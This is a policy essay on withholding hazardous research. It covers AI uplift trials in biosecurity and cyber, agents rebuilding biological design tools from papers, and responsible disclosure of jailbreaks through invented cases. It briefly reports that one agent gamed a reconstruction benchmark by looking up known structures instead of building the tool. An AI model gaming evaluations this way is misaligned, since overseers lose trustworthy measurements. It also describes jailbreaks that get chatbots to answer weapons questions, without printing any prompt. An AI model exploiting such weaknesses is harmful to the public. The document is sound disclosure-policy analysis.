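These studies may also have recruited the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts fit the Goldilocks zone better than complete novices because they have laboratory skills but may lack the particular method. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practical experience in the relevant techniques, so their trial can't show how a missing protocol affects someone with partial training.

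### Cyberattack, and tools that agents rebuild

Lack of expertise seems to have become a much weaker obstacle to cyberattacks within a few months. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. The trial found no statistically significant uplift from AI, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges even with it. By June 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues had concluded in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agents available in April made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. They compared the agents' own performance with people's, so their conclusion assumes that a novice can use an agent effectively.

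All of these trials varied access to AI. None tested withholding directly by giving one group a complete paper and another a redacted version. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) came closer, but it tested AI agents instead of people. It asked four agents to rebuild selected functions of three biological AI tools, giving them either the abstract or the full paper. The agents had the training data and 12 hours on one graphics processor, but no internet access or original code.

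| Tool | Score with abstract only | Score with full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool that designs molecules | 101% | 100% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences | 85% | 92% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | No clear reproduction | No clear reproduction | $31.24 |

Each score is an average across the agents, expressed as a percentage of the original tool's score. For the two simpler tools, withholding the code gave little protection, and withholding nearly the whole paper gave only slightly more. On RFdiffusion3, one agent got high scores by looking up known structures instead of building the tool.

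Both successes are a little less worrying than they look. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it showed signs that the agent remembered details from its own training. The molecule designer is a better test of secrecy because its code has never been public. But the score measured only whether the molecules were chemically valid, which falls far short of showing that they are useful. The agents also had the training data, and without it they might have failed. Muthupandiyan and colleagues therefore suggest looking more closely at controls on data.

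Withholding detail therefore seems most likely to stop novices when the work is physical and complicated, and least likely when an agent can test its own attempts on a computer. Many projects involve both kinds of work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that agents can let more people run biological design tools and let experts try far more designs. Removing some detail from a paper would do little to limit what those experts can try.

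### Where researchers take their results

A researcher can move to a new outlet more easily than a banned community can. r/The_Donald needed a new site and thousands of members willing to follow, but a researcher can publish a jailbreak with only a preprint server or an account on X. The researcher also keeps the knowledge, as a banned speaker does. But researchers usually work under their own names and depend on employers and reviewers who may hold a reckless publication against them, so they have much more to lose than someone posting under a pseudonym on Reddit.

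The only direct evidence on whether restrictive terms change where people publish is anecdotal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many people who find jailbreaks post them on X instead of accepting an NDA. They quote a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Testing a model for harmful answers can also break the developer's usage policy, so people have another reason not to report what they find.

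Private sale is even harder to observe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by Anthropic that, without legitimate and well-paid reporting channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. That is plausible, but the warning doesn't measure how often such sales happen. The posts on X are inconclusive too, because some of the people who posted them might have gone public whatever the terms.

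Anthropic's two reporting programmes could help test whether NDAs push people towards posting jailbreaks publicly, because only the weapons programme requires an NDA. If they do, public posts about cyber jailbreaks of Anthropic's models should have fallen relative to posts about weapons jailbreaks after the cyber programme opened. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. The dispute over Fable 5 would complicate it, because it drew attention to cyber jailbreaks at about the time the programme opened.

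If researchers do move, the result may be worse than it was with Reddit's bans. The_Donald shrank when it left Reddit, but a jailbreak that would have stayed in a developer's inbox gains readers when the person who found it posts it on X. The narrower NDAs that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose could reduce this risk with few drawbacks.

### Late removal and visible secrecy

Removing a working method late achieves even less than removing a post late, because saved copies of the method still work. AI models may also be able to repeat parts of a protocol if a developer collected it for training before the authors withdrew the paper. The agents appeared to remember ProteinMPNN, which is moderate evidence that this can happen.

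The exception is a flaw that the developer can fix. Someone who has posted a jailbreak too early should take it down, but contacting the developer matters more than trying to get copies removed.

The findings on visible suppression carry over less well. The cases of the AACS key and the immobiliser paper suggest that a lab can safely announce that it is withholding something as long as nobody outside the lab has a copy. Coding agents make this less safe. News reports about the immobiliser did not let readers rebuild the attack, but an agent may be able to rebuild some software from an abstract. An announcement also gives people a reason to try, as it did for the two students who replicated GPT-2.

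### An audience and a capable reader

A hateful community needs an audience, but a method needs only one reader who can and will use it. How much a smaller readership helps depends on how common such readers are. The same calculation as for attacks by the invented forum's core members gives the chance that at least one reader is dangerous:

| Dangerous readers | 10,000 readers | 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|
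| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 0.1% |

When dangerous readers are fairly common, cutting the readership by 90% lowers the risk by only about a third. When they are extremely rare, it lowers the risk by about 90%, much as it would for abuse. So reach can still matter despite the objection that one reader is enough. That objection is stronger if dangerous readers are actively searching, because they are then more likely than other people to be among the 1,000 who still find the method.

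Limiting a paper's readership also keeps it from defenders, who lose little if they already know about the problem. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that warning people is redundant when a technology has a single, obvious misuse. They also note that large technology companies can often work out a paper's findings for themselves. A small company running someone else's model probably can't.

A lab can choose what to withhold based on which attackers it worries about most. In Shevlane and Dafoe's account, the basic insight helps capable groups that couldn't quite have discovered it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Publishing the insight without the code is therefore a sensible precaution against novices but a poor one against a well-funded state.

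Leaks and rediscovery are the main threats to a result withheld before publication, and studies of bans barely cover either. The poor record of late takedowns is therefore no reason to expect withholding to fail.

### Three invented cases

The cases below are invented, but each resembles a decision that labs and outside researchers already face.

| Question | Jailbreak of one hosted model | Jailbreak that also works on open-weight models | Capability evaluation with biological protocol detail |
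|---|---|---|---|
| Is it already public? | No, although it combines known techniques | No, and nobody has released a version of the open-weight model without safeguards | The individual steps are public, but the corrected protocol is not |
| Who can fix it? | The developer, for every user at once | Developers can fix hosted models, but nobody can fix downloaded copies | The developer can add safeguards to the model, but the protocol will still work |
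| How likely is rediscovery? | Likely within months | Likely within months | Slow for laboratory work, faster for anything an agent can test on a computer |
| Who gains from the detail? | Motivated people with little skill | The same people, for as long as they use the old copies | Mostly people with some laboratory training |
| Who must know? | The developer | All affected developers, and companies that run the open-weight model | The developer, government evaluators, and DNA suppliers if the result exposes a gap in screening |

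Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes one company's hosted chatbot answer questions about weapons, but the prompt fails on every other model she tries. She should send the developer the full prompt immediately and set a date for publishing a general account, perhaps 30 days later. If outsiders rediscover such a jailbreak four times a year on average, the chance that nobody does so within 30 days is about 72%.

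After the fix, she should publish that the jailbreak existed, what general kind of weakness it exploited, and how long the developer took to fix it. She can share the exact prompt with vetted testers, but should not publish it until slight variations have stopped working too. She should never publish the chatbot's answers about weapons, because they stay dangerous after the fix. If the developer doesn't reply by the deadline, she should tell a government institute such as AISI and publish the general account without the prompt.

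If there is evidence that attackers are already using the jailbreak, the researcher should publish a warning at once instead of waiting, but still leave out the prompt. Delay would mainly keep the news from people who could respond, such as companies that have built the chatbot into their own products.

**A jailbreak that also works on open-weight models.** Suppose the same prompt works on two hosted models and one that anyone can download. The researcher should tell both hosted models' developers at the same time and publish the general finding once they have fixed the flaw or a deadline has passed. She should also warn the open-weight model's developer, which can make its next release more resistant. Companies that run the current version need a warning too, so they can filter requests before they reach the model. They may need only examples of what to block, and giving each of them the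 full prompt would make a leak more likely.

A 30-day embargo on the prompt itself would make little sense, because downloaded copies of the model will be just as vulnerable on day 31. The researcher should withhold the prompt with no release date, but reconsider every six months or so.

The advice on the prompt would change if somebody released a version of the open-weight model with its safeguards removed, or if another freely available model already gave equally useful answers. An attacker could then get the same help without a jailbreak, so once the hosted models resisted the prompt, publishing it would add little danger and would help people study the weakness.

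The company Reflection made a similar comparison before releasing its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that tested whether Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Reflection concluded that neither model gave them material help. A small trial with one extreme result can't establish that, but comparing a release with what people can already get is the right approach.

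Suppose a lab tests whether its new model helps people carry out a hazardous biological laboratory procedure, and its internal report contains a corrected protocol and the conversations in which the model's advice worked. The lab should publish how many people took part, their training, what the comparison group could use, and the success rates with margins of error. It should delay saying which parts of the work the model helped with most until it has tested its safeguards on those parts.

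The lab should privately share the tasks and marking criteria with government evaluators and a few vetted outsiders so they can independently check the conclusion. It should withhold the protocol and the successful conversations indefinitely. MLCommons's standard of the worst realistic harm supports this.

Publishing a protocol is not justified merely because each step already appears somewhere online. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues could search the internet freely, yet many in the language-model group still combined the wrong materials. A document that identifies the working combination of materials can save a reader months.

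A lab can also avoid much of this problem when it designs the study. Hong and colleagues used a harmless virus and had experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks of publication. This let them publish their success criteria and results in considerable detail. The assessment was not completely independent, because two of the study's funders each had a representative on the advisory board.

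The advice to withhold the protocol would change if a standard laboratory manual already contained a complete, working version. Secrecy would then protect almost nothing while stopping other scientists from checking the lab's work. The case for secrecy would weaken less if an open-weight model could produce the protocol, because novices often can't tell a chatbot's correct answer from a wrong one, and publishing the lab's version would show them which was correct.
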